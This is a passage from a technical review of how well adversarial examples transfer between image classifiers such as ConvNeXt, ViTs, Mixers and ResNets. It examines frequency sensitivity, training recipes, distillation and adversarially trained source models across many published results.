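| DeiT-S | 89.5 | 96.3 | 3.1 |

Swin-S shares ConvNeXt's recipe, pyramid and 4×4 patches, and has similar blocks. Yet it gains clearly less than ConvNeXt-L, and only about as much as CaiT-S, which has a constant grid. Something more specific to ConvNeXt must therefore matter for transfer between its versions. The depthwise convolution is an obvious candidate, and small details of the blocks could also contribute.

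ViT-S and DeiT-S provide another check because they share an architecture, but usually only DeiT-S has a training recipe like ConvNeXt's. If a shared recipe explained the gains, DeiT-S should gain more than ViT-S, but it gains slightly less.

Given these comparisons, the recipe probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain part of it. The set of five also includes adversarially trained sources, which raise many rates at this budget and may hide a modest effect of the recipe. A more direct test would use the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues trained with the modern recipe as a step in designing ConvNeXt. If pairing that network with ViT-B raised the metaformer average from 30.5% to near 37.8%, the recipe would account for most of ConvNeXt-T's advantage.

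A source set with no adversarially trained networks would also help. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses ConvNeXt as the only source in one test, but it generates new images of the same object instead of perturbing an image within a fixed budget, so its success rates aren't comparable.

### Other modern convolutional networks

ConvNeXt looks very different as a target in *NAT*, which trains generators to disrupt individual neurons in the source network. The table compares this attack with four older generator attacks on some of the networks that the paper groups as hybrid or efficient. EdgeNeXt, Visformer and MaxViT are hybrids, FocalNet replaces attention with convolutions and gates, and RDNet is a modernized DenseNet.

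| Target | Four older attacks (%) | NAT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvMixer | 35.8–48.6 | 76.1 |
| EdgeNeXt | 33.0–47.9 | 73.3 |
| Visformer | 28.7–44.6 | 71.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 44.3–51.3 | 70.9 |
| EfficientNet | 28.7–37.3 | 60.6 |
| RDNet | 18.0–26.7 | 50.7 |
| FocalNet | 19.2–33.4 | 45.7 |
| Mixer | 24.6–31.7 | 32.4 |
| MaxViT | 12.7–18.4 | 22.9 |

Here ConvNeXt is one of the easier targets, and all five attacks fool it more often than EfficientNet. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues without a ConvNeXt source, EfficientNet was far easier to fool, at 64.7% compared with 26.2% for ConvNeXt. The studies used different attacks, and generator attacks may exploit different weaknesses from those exploited by attacks that compute a perturbation for each image. The studies may also have used different sizes of ConvNeXt. Either way, ConvNeXt-L's low rate doesn't show that ConvNeXts in general are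 hard to fool.

The rates also vary widely among networks without attention other than Mixer, from 45.7% for FocalNet to 76.1% for ConvMixer. Knowing that a modern network mixes tokens by convolution is therefore not enough to predict how easy it is to fool.

EfficientNet dates from 2019, before ViT, but it already had depthwise convolutions and inverted bottlenecks, which ConvNeXt later adopted. *RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests EfficientNet-B0 alongside two other convolutional targets. Its targeted attack sets a small random share of the source's weights to zero at each step, so that the perturbation can't depend too heavily on a few of them. These are the attack's success rates at 16/255, in percent.

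| Source | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 68.4 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| ViT | 56.8 | 36.4 | 68.2 |

When the source changes from Inception-v3 to ViT, the rates on DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 fall by 12 points each, while the rate on EfficientNet-B0 rises by 7. Of the eleven attacks Su and colleagues compared, ten fool EfficientNet-B0 more often than DenseNet-121 when the source is ViT, but none do when it is Inception-v3.

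EfficientNet-B0 therefore seems to share more weaknesses with ViT than the other two networks do. Depthwise convolutions and inverted bottlenecks can't fully explain this, because MobileNetV2 has both and its rates change as DenseNet-121's do. EfficientNet-B0 also has a smooth activation function, layers that reweight its channels for each image, and usually a longer training run with stronger augmentation. Any of these could be responsible, and ConvNeXt shares the smooth activation and the heavier training.

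## Frequency sensitivity as an explanation of transfer

Networks with different architectures might share weaknesses because they respond to the same kind of detail in an image. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad shapes, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and sharp edges. Several groups think a network's reliance on high frequencies affects how well its adversarial examples transfer.

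Shao and colleagues proposed frequency sensitivity in 2021 to explain why adversarial examples made on ViTs fool convolutional networks more often than the reverse. They argue that architecture determines how heavily a network relies on high-frequency detail, and that perturbations exploiting such detail are specific to the source model. An attack on a source model that responds weakly to high frequencies has to use more general features, so its perturbations should transfer better. They tested only the link between architecture and reliance on high frequencies, and present the rest as an assumption.

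### Filtering the perturbation

Their test starts with an ordinary PGD perturbation, computed on the network under test. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites it as a table of 224×224 coefficients, one for each wave pattern. A mask $M$ of zeros and ones keeps one band of frequencies, and the inverse transform turns the result back into pixels:

$$x^{\mathrm{freq}} = x + \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^{\mathrm{adv}}-x)\odot M\big)$$

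The low-pass mask keeps a 32×32 block of coefficients and the high-pass mask a 192×192 block. The table shows accuracy in percent for a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 2.6/255). ResNet50-32x4d is the ordinary convolutional network in the comparison.

| Network | Clean | Low band only | High band only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
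| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The plain ViTs stand out for their resistance in the last column. Mixer-B/16 uses the same patches as ViT-B/16 but does far worse, so patch embedding alone doesn't give this resistance. Attention alone doesn't either, because ViT-B/16-Res is less resistant than ViT-B/16 despite having the same attention layers and pretraining data. The most likely cause of that difference is the convolutions in front of the transformer in ViT-B/16-Res.

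Comparisons between the two bands are less meaningful, because the low band holds 2% of the coefficients and the high band 73%. As expected from this difference in size, most networks are more robust to the low-band perturbations. ViT-L/16 is the exception, since low-band perturbations damage it almost as much as high-band ones.

The filter also acts only after PGD has finished, so a network's high-band accuracy depends both on how much of the perturbation PGD put in that band and on how strongly the network responds to it. An attack restricted to high frequencies from the start might lower ViT-B/16's accuracy more than the filtered perturbation does.

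The paper's "full-pass" results also contain an error. They should repeat the ordinary PGD figures, but for Mixer-B/16 and ConvNeXt-S they match the AutoAttack figures. At a budget of 0.001, the full-pass accuracy of ConvNeXt-S is 15.9%, while the paper's separate PGD table gives 42.4%. For Mixer-B/16 the two numbers are 34.5% and 41.9%. The error makes ConvNeXt-S look much less robust to PGD than ResNet50-32x4d (28.2%), when it is actually more robust. If the filtered results for Mixer-B/16 and ConvNeXt-S also come from AutoAttack, they aren't strictly comparable with those for the other networks.

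Shao and colleagues also show pictures of features from each network's first block. Edges and lines are clear in the convolutional networks' features but not in those of ViT-B/16. These pictures are weak evidence because they enlarged the images eightfold on each side for the ViTs, so each 16×16 patch covered only 2×2 original pixels and contained hardly any fine detail.

### Filtering the image and changing its phase

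Benz and colleagues filtered clean images instead of perturbations and measured the drop in accuracy. When they removed high frequencies, accuracy fell more sharply for the convolutional networks than for the ViTs and Mixers, and more sharply for the Mixers than for the ViTs over the middle of the range. When they removed low frequencies, accuracy fell most sharply for the ViTs. They conclude that Mixer follows the convolutional trend, which agrees with the high-band results above, although Mixer looks more like an intermediate case when high frequencies are removed.

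An attack that changes pixel values directly may favour transformers in these comparisons, because it tends to put its changes into high frequencies. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore attacked the frequencies themselves. The Fourier transform describes each wave by a magnitude $A$, which is its strength, and a phase $\phi$, which sets where its crests fall. Their phase attack leaves the magnitudes alone and looks for a small shift $\delta$ that causes an error:

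$$\mathcal{F}\{x\} = A\,e^{i\phi},\qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{A\,e^{i(\phi+\delta)}\big\}$$

For the same loss of image quality, the pixel attack was the strongest against two ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. Restricting the phase attack to the highest frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 but much weaker against ViT-B. ViTs therefore have their own weaknesses at low frequencies, which standard attacks may miss.

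Training can evidently change which frequencies matter to a model even when the architecture stays the same. DeiT-S trained with a convolutional teacher was more vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a ResNet, but DeiT-S trained without a teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar division on three datasets of small images. They blurred clean images and adversarial examples by the same amount and compared accuracy. With only the lowest frequencies left, convolutional networks were about equally accurate on both, but ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on the adversarial examples.

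An earlier study, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), found the opposite using DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The perturbations for ViT-B/16 spread over almost the whole frequency spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies. The choice of attack may explain the disagreement. If so, the frequencies in a perturbation depend on the attack as well as the network.

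### Does sensitivity predict transfer?

None of these experiments measured transfer. They tested each network on perturbations made against it or on filtered clean images, and its response to those doesn't necessarily predict how its adversarial examples affect other networks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relationship between the robustness of defended CIFAR-10 networks to direct attack and how well their examples transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, but with only about ten networks, even a moderately strong relationship could have gone undetected.

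Under high-band perturbations, ViT-B/16 keeps five times as much accuracy as Mixer-B/16, so by Shao and colleagues' reasoning it should be the better source for transfer attacks. In the transfer tests by Benz and colleagues, however, adversarial examples from the two models fool ResNet-50 equally often. Results with universal perturbations are similar. Judging only by eye, Benz and colleagues thought the patterns from Mixer looked less smooth than those from other networks, and the pattern from ViT-L/16 the smoothest, but ViT-L/16's pattern fools ResNet-50 hardly more often than Mixer-B's.

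Two opposite effects could be cancelling out. Mixer's perturbations might contain more source-specific detail, which would reduce transfer, but ResNet-50 also relies on high frequencies and may respond to some of that detail. One could test this by applying the filter from Shao and colleagues to perturbations from both sources before trying them on ResNet-50. If the effects do cancel, removing the high band should reduce transfer from Mixer much more than from ViT, provided the filtered perturbations are rescaled to equal size.

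It may be more useful to consider the target's frequency sensitivity. A network that responds weakly to high frequencies should resist perturbations that depend on them, whether or not those perturbations are specific to their source. ResNet-50's examples would then fail on ViTs, while ViTs' low-frequency examples could still fool ResNets, since ResNet50-32x4d loses about as much accuracy to its own low-band perturbations as ViT-B/16 does. This would also explain why ResNet-50's examples fool Mixer-B/16 more often than ViT-B/16. It doesn't explain why ResNet examples rarely fooled ConvNeXt-L in Zheng and colleagues' tests, given that ConvNeXt-S is as sensitive to high-band perturbations as Mixer-B/16. However, the two ConvNeXts differ in size, so this is not a decisive counterexample.

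### Changing a source's sensitivity

The most direct test would change only how strongly a source model responds to high frequencies. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) come close in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They took ResNets from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, and replaced the ReLU activations with smoother ones before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. A parameter $\beta$ sets the smoothness, with $\beta=1$ giving ordinary ReLU. To measure sensitivity to a frequency band, they gradually blended that band of one image into another and recorded how much the network's output changed. The ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity is higher for networks that rely more on low frequencies.

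The table shows this ratio next to source and target accuracy under PGD perturbations made on the source, with a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255). Lower target accuracy means better transfer.

| Source → target | $\beta$ | Low/high ratio | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | 1.0 | 1.59 | 41.2 | 55.3 |
| | 0.9 | 2.01 | 40.7 | 54.8 |
| | 0.8 | 2.24 | 28.1 | 54.4 |
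| | 0.7 | 2.39 | 26.6 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-101 → ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 33.9 | 53.9 |
| | 0.9 | 0.64 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| | 0.8 | 0.58 | 22.4 | 53.0 |
| | 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.7 | 52.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the source, transfer improves as the ratio rises, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the target's accuracy falls by less than two points as the ratio increases by half. With ResNet-101 as the source, changing $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the ratio but makes transfer slightly worse. Chang and colleagues averaged over 5,000 adversarial examples, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

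Smoother activations mostly lowered the sources' accuracy under attack, so transfer may have improved simply because more of the perturbations succeeded on the source. For ResNet-101, the one setting that made transfer worse was also the one where the attack succeeded least often on the source. Smoothness may also help for reasons unrelated to frequency. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that transfer correlates strongly with how smooth the source's loss is and with how closely its gradients resemble the target's.

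The ratios can also differ widely within a family. The unmodified ViT-B/16 has a ratio of 3.18, twice that of ResNet-50, but ResNet-50's ratio is almost three times that of ResNet-101. Whether a network is convolutional is therefore a weaker predictor of its frequency sensitivity than the usual contrast with transformers suggests.

An older experiment found the opposite of what Shao and colleagues would expect. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images without their high frequencies and placed the same filter in front of each network during the attack. The resulting perturbations were mostly low-frequency. On all three datasets, they transferred less well to a network trained on ordinary images as the filter became stricter, although they should have transferred well if low-frequency perturbations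 were more general. Perturbations from networks trained only on high frequencies also transferred less as the filter removed more of the image. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that a perturbation must cover a wide part of the spectrum to be effective.

These networks had to classify images that were missing much of their information, so they probably learned unusual features, which may explain the poor transfer. Still, the results fit better with the idea that transfer depends on the source and target using the same frequencies than with the idea that low frequencies always transfer well.

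### Attacks that favour some frequencies

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) supports the same distinction, though its attack queries the target instead of transferring examples to it. Tuning the attack to the single most effective frequency for ResNet-50 raised success on that model by up to 8.5 points but lowered it by 21 points on a ViT.

Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, tried to correct for such a mismatch in transfer attacks. They measured the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy in the source's gradients and found 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. Their attack blurs each gradient to obtain its low-frequency part, treats the remainder as the high-frequency part, and keeps separate momentum for each, so that the high frequencies can't drown out the low ones. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, this split alone changed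 the success rate of the momentum attack as follows:

| Target | Momentum attack (%) | With split frequencies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.9 | 33.9 |

ViT-B/16 gains most, as expected if ResNet-50's perturbations contain too little low-frequency content to fool it. Mixer gains less, which is consistent with the filtering tests, where it followed the same trend as the convolutional networks. But the difference between the two gains is small for a sample of 1,024 images, so it should be treated with caution. The split attack also adds a full step for each part, so it can move up to twice as far per iteration as the ordinary attack.

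The complete attack includes two further changes, and Wang, Gao and Xu report an average gain of 6.6 points across eight base attacks. In their broader test with five convolutional sources, two budgets and two of those base attacks, the gain averages only about 1.1 points, and in two cases the success rate falls. Correcting the balance of frequencies therefore removes little of what limits transfer. They used no ViT or Mixer as a source, so the two gradient ratios can't be compared with transfer rates from the same networks.

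Other recent attacks do add low-frequency content and transfer well. Shaar and colleagues search for perturbations through the decoder of an image generator, which concentrates the changes at low frequencies. *TESSER* (2025) smooths perturbations made on ViTs to reduce their high-frequency share. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) amplifies the image's middle and low frequencies during the attack. Gao and colleagues argue that different ViTs respond similarly to these frequencies but differently to high ones, though they don't measure that difference directly.

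The newer attack's strongest competitor, GNS-HFA, amplifies high frequencies instead. With Visformer-S as the source and a budget of 8/255, it fools ViT-B/16 on 49.1% of images, compared with 18.5% for the ordinary momentum attack. GNS-HFA also rescales gradients, and the newer attack suppresses some gradients, so neither result isolates the effect of frequency. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also argues for disrupting high-frequency information, because classifiers depend on it.

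*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) examined whether low-frequency attacks work because of the frequencies themselves or because the restriction leaves fewer perturbations to search. The same question applies to the newer methods, since any change that keeps an attack from overfitting its source network can improve transfer. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured frequency sensitivity across varied source networks and correlated it with their transfer rates under the same attack.

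## How training affects transfer when the architecture is fixed

Two ResNet-50s with different weights can differ greatly as sources of adversarial examples. Benz and colleagues attacked an ordinary version, trained on ImageNet-1K, and the semi-weakly supervised (SWSL) version, pretrained on hashtagged images (940 million, according to Shao and colleagues). Adversarial examples from the ordinary version fooled ResNet-18 on 80.6% of images, and those from the SWSL version on 49.4%. The gap was much smaller against other architecture families, with 17.7% versus 15.3% on ViT-B and 28.4% versus 23.6% on Mixer-B.

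### Does training matter only within a family?

Clean errors make up much of the low rates, so they hide part of the difference. The table gives corrected rates in percent.

| Target | Ordinary ResNet-50 | SWSL ResNet-50 | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 76.8 | 39.5 | 49% |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 71.1 | 51.9 | 27% |
| Mixer-B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 33% |
| Mixer-L | 18.1 | 12.4 | 32% |
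| ViT-B | 9.3 | 6.6 | 29% |
| ViT-L | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3% |

Attacks from the SWSL version transfer about a third less often to the Mixers and ViT-B. The drop is still largest for the ordinary ResNet-18, and the gap is wider when measured in odds, with the odds of fooling ResNet-18 falling by a factor of five, compared with about 1.5 for Mixer-B and ViT-B. With 1,000 images, the ViT-B difference could be chance. ViT-L is fooled too rarely to support a conclusion.

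Part of the large fall on ResNet-18 comes from a mismatch in training, which is clearest when ResNet-18 is the source and the two ResNet-50s are the targets. Adversarial images made on the ordinary ResNet-18 fool the ordinary ResNet-50 80.2% of the time and the SWSL one 48.0% of the time. For images made on the SWSL ResNet-18, the rates are 60.6% and 55.5%. SWSL training therefore makes ResNet-18 a worse source against the ordinary ResNet-50 but a better one against the SWSL ResNet-50, which couldn't happen if it only weakened the source. ResNets trained on the same data share weaknesses beyond those that come from their architecture.

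I-FGSM fooled the SWSL ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images when it used that network's own gradients. Under PGD at 0.3/255, the SWSL version is slightly easier to fool than the ordinary one (89.8% versus 85.3% after correction), although attacks transfer less well both from it and to it. Robustness to direct attack is therefore a poor predictor of transfer in either direction.

Benz and colleagues attacked the ViTs without ImageNet-21k pretraining only directly, so their results don't show how pretraining changes transfer. PGD at 0.3/255 fooled ViT-B/16 on 59.9% of images with pretraining and 63.0% without. For ViT-L/16, the rates were 55.3% and 71.0%. Shao and colleagues conclude that pretraining on more clean images doesn't significantly improve robustness, which fits the ViT-B/16 results better than the ViT-L/16 results.

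### Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing

The SWSL comparison changed the amount of data, the labels and the length of training together. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* changed one part of the training at a time, with three random seeds for each setting. It kept the source architecture fixed, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet).

The table shows PGD's average transfer rate (%) at 8/255 across four convolutional targets with ordinary training. Mixup and CutMix alter 10% of the training images at the weak setting and 90% at the strong setting. Label smoothing moves 10% of each label's probability to the wrong classes at the weak setting and 50% at the strong setting. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, covers a larger area at the strong setting.

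| Added to the source's training | CIFAR-10, weak | CIFAR-10, strong | ImageNette, weak | ImageNette, strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81 | – | 27 | – |
| Cutout | 80 | 65 | 26 | 23 |
| Mixup | 60 | 34 | 17 | 10 |
| Label smoothing | 50 | 53 | 11 | 9 |
| CutMix | 48 | 19 | 14 | 8 |

Strong CutMix cuts the CIFAR-10 transfer rate by more than three quarters without any change in architecture. CutMix also reduces transfer to commercial image classifiers, whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, examples from the ordinary ImageNette source fooled Alibaba Cloud's classifier on 52.2% of images, compared with 29.2% for those from the CutMix source.

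The training recipes of DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt all include mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, while the original ResNet-50 recipe includes none of them. If the effect carries over to ConvNeXt, its training puts it at a disadvantage when it is compared with ResNet-50 as a source, regardless of its blocks. The newer torchvision weights that the 2026 review recommends for ResNets should also make worse sources than the old ones, so studies that switch to them would report lower transfer rates for the same architecture.

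### Smooth losses and similar gradients

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the differences with two quantities. Let $J_s$ and $J_t$ be the losses of the source and the target:

$$\sigma_s = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 J_s(x,y)\big)\big],\qquad S_{st} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x J_s\cdot\nabla_x J_t}{\|\nabla_x J_s\|_2\,\|\nabla_x J_t\|_2}\right]$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, so $\sigma_s$ measures how quickly the source's gradient varies as the image changes, and is small for a smooth source. $S_{st}$ is the cosine similarity between the source's and target's gradients at the clean image. An attack that follows the source's gradient helps against the target only if the two gradients point in similar directions. At a larger perturbation budget, that direction must also remain useful further from the clean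 image.

The measurements fit this account. Across the differently trained CIFAR-10 sources, the correlation between gradient similarity and transfer to ResNet-50 falls from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and transfer rises from 0.54 to 0.75. Together the two quantities explain 69% to 92% of the variance in transfer, depending on the target and the budget. They are of little use to an attacker for predicting transfer, though, because measuring gradient similarity, $S_{st}$, requires the target's gradients.

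Augmentation reduces transfer by making the source model's gradients less similar to the target's. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 have a gradient similarity of 0.141. Training the ResNet-18 with mixup or CutMix lowers this to about 0.036. Label smoothing lowers it to 0.047 and also makes the source model smoother, but the added smoothness doesn't make up for the lower similarity.

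The ordinary source fooled VGG16 more often than the mixup-trained source did even when VGG16 was itself trained with mixup, so the result is not limited to targets trained without augmentation. This was despite the gradients being more alike when both models used mixup, with a similarity of 0.160 compared with 0.038 when only the target did. SWSL sources, by contrast, do well against SWSL targets.

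| Training of the VGG16 target | Ordinary source (%) | Source trained like the target (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutout | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Mixup | 69.3 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 46.7 |
| Mild adversarial training | 51.3 | 77.0 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 22.5 | 69.6 |

I would not generalize too far from ResNet-18 and VGG16 on small images, but this bears on the ConvNeXt results.

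ConvNeXt-T did well against metaformers in the DRAP tests, and a shared training recipe was one possible reason. In these tests, a source that shares mixup, CutMix or label smoothing with its target transfers worse than a source trained with none of them, so ConvNeXt-T may have done well despite its recipe. However, DRAP trains its sources further before attacking them, which could undo some of the recipe's effect.

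The ordinary source's rates in the table also suggest that augmentation does little to protect a target. They range from 69% to 80% for the first four networks, compared with 71% for an ordinary VGG16 at 8/255, probably the same budget as in the table. If augmentation also does little to protect larger networks, the training recipe is unlikely to explain why ConvNeXt-L was so hard to fool.

### A ViT with a different recipe

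Training can greatly affect transfer across families, as a test in the same paper shows. The test compared two public versions of ViT-B/16. One was pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned with mixup and RandAugment. The other was trained only on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. PGD images made on the pretrained version at 16/255 fooled six convolutional targets 38.9% of the time on average. Those made on the SAM version fooled them 60.6% of the time, although the SAM version is the less accurate classifier (80.2% compared with 84.5%). For ViT-B/32, the averages were 39.3% for the pretrained version and 55.0% for the SAM version.

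The paper suggests that the usual way of training ViTs has limited their transfer. The comparison can't show which part of the training is responsible, because the SAM version differs in pretraining, augmentation and optimizer. SAM probably accounts for a good part of the difference, since it raised the average rate from 81% to 97% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where nothing else changed.

Training alone produced a gap of more than 20 points, so the tie between ViT-B and Mixer-B as sources against ResNet-50 is also less informative. A differently trained version of either network could have broken it.

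### Soft labels from a teacher

Distillation trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, the teacher. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, used it to test whether mixed images or their labels cause the harm. Standard CutMix labels an image by area, so if 60% shows a dog and 40% a cat, the label is 60% dog and 40% cat. A teacher instead computes its probabilities from the mixed image, and may also give some probability to other breeds or to a sofa in the background.

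They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet in several ways and attacked nine networks, all either Inception models or defended ones, at 16/255. The averages were:

| Training of ResNet-18 | Transfer rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 60.4 |
| Cutout, standard labels | 58.4 |
| Mixup, standard labels | 53.5 |
| CutMix, standard labels | 52.0 |
| CutMix, labels from a ResNet-18 teacher | 78.3 |

The last two rows use the same kind of images and differ only in the labels, yet they are 26 points apart, so CutMix images aren't harmful in themselves. This fits the finding in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that augmentations that change the labels reduce gradient similarity most, and that cutout, which doesn't change them, reduces it least.

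On CIFAR-10, distillation without CutMix barely changed transfer from ResNet-18, because the teacher's predictions on its own training images were so confident that they nearly matched the ordinary labels. With CutMix, the transfer rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 73.0% to 90.7%. The choice of teacher also matters. A DenseNet-121 source averaged 79.6% on the nine ImageNet targets with a DenseNet-121 teacher and 90.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher.

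Yang and colleagues used no transformer as source, teacher or target, but their results are a reason to check the effect of distillation in comparisons that include LeViT or the distilled version of DeiT.

### Stopping early

An older result is consistent with this. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved the weights of five convolutional networks throughout training and generated attacks from each saved version. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255, MI-FGSM attacks from the fully trained ResNet-18 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 26.6%, while attacks from an earlier version of the same network reduced it to 5.6%. When the source and target were both ResNet-18s, attacks transferred best from versions saved between epochs 20 and 40, although validation loss was lowest after epoch 80.

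The gain was less dependable on ImageNet. Using the early version of ResNet-18 to attack GoogLeNet lowered the target's accuracy only from 24.1% to 18.3%, while using the early version of DenseNet-121 to attack ResNet-18 lowered it from 17.1% to 5.3%. Attacks from the early version of MobileNetV2 were slightly more effective against two targets and slightly less effective against three.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the gain to lower curvature and more general gradients, which are close to the two quantities that the 2023 work later measured. They picked the best epoch after seeing the transfer results, which slightly overstates the gain, but for nearly all attacks the same epoch was best against every target. An attacker could therefore choose the epoch by testing on their own networks.

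### Adversarially trained sources

Mild adversarial training gives the clearest evidence that a source model's training can affect transfer more across architecture families than within one. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s trained against perturbations of different Euclidean lengths as source models for targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255.

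| Length in training | Eight convolutional targets | ViT-B/32 | CLIP (ViT-B/32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

At a length of 0.1, the average attack success rate on convolutional targets rises by a factor of 1.7, and the rate on ViT rises by a factor of more than eight. The amount of training that gives the best transfer also differs between the two kinds of target. At a length of 1, the convolutional average has already dropped, while the transformers are still getting easier to fool.

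Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks rely on features that all ordinary networks use to some extent. To test this, they altered each image so that the source's last hidden layer responded as it did to a different image, then compared the target's responses to the altered image and that other image. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, the cosine similarity between ViT's responses was 0.066. It reached 0.206 with slightly robust sources and fell back to 0.086 with the most robust one. Very robust networks probably ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use.

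Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa extended the comparison to transformer sources in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025). They adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and ViTs with a budget of 2/255. For the transfer test, they chose four small sources (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger targets (seven convolutional networks and ViT-B/16), using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255 using MIG, which adds momentum to gradients averaged over darker copies of the image.

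They report that ordinary targets keep an average accuracy of 32.9% against ordinary sources and 26.6% against adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained targets keep 48.1% and 13.2%, respectively, but they start from 64% accuracy on clean images, compared with 78% for ordinary targets. The next table therefore converts the detailed results into corrected transfer rates, in percent. "Robust" means adversarially trained.

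| Source → target | Ordinary → ordinary | Robust → ordinary | Ordinary → robust | Robust → robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional → convolutional | 65 | 71 | 27 | 86 |
| Convolutional → ViT | 37 | 59 | 19 | 72 |
| ViT → convolutional | 47 | 56 | 23 | 63 |
| ViT → ViT | 60 | 53 | 29 | 90 |

Adversarially training the convolutional sources raises their transfer to normally trained targets by 6 points when the target is convolutional and by 21 points when it is ViT-B/16. Adversarially training ViT-Tiny raises its transfer to convolutional targets by 9 points and lowers its transfer to ViT-B/16 by 7. The gap between families shrinks in both cases, so a normally trained source's poor transfer to another family is partly due to how it was trained.

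Robust targets resist attacks from ordinary sources well and attacks from robust sources badly, whatever the architecture. Awad and colleagues see a risk in this, since publishing a defended network gives attackers a better source for attacking other defended networks. They explain the pattern with a few attribution maps, which illustrate the idea but aren't enough to establish it. In these maps, a robust DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responds to feathers and background.

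These comparisons fix the architecture, but adversarial training isn't the only difference between the networks. The ordinary networks use public TensorFlow weights trained with their designers' recipes, while Awad and colleagues trained the robust convolutional networks without extra augmentation and stopped them early. Either change could improve transfer by itself. The robust ViTs were trained with a different optimizer for 300 epochs, so the rows for convolutional and ViT sources also differ in training recipe. The last row is based on only one pair of networks, with one ViT on each side.

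The training may also have been too strong to produce good source models for attacking ordinary targets. A change of 2/255 to every pixel of a 224×224 image has a Euclidean length of about 3, well above the range in which Springer and colleagues found the best transfer.

### One recipe for both families

A fair test of architecture would require training convolutional networks and transformers in the same way and then measuring transfer between them. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for matched training, but it measures only robustness to direct attacks and accuracy on unusual images.

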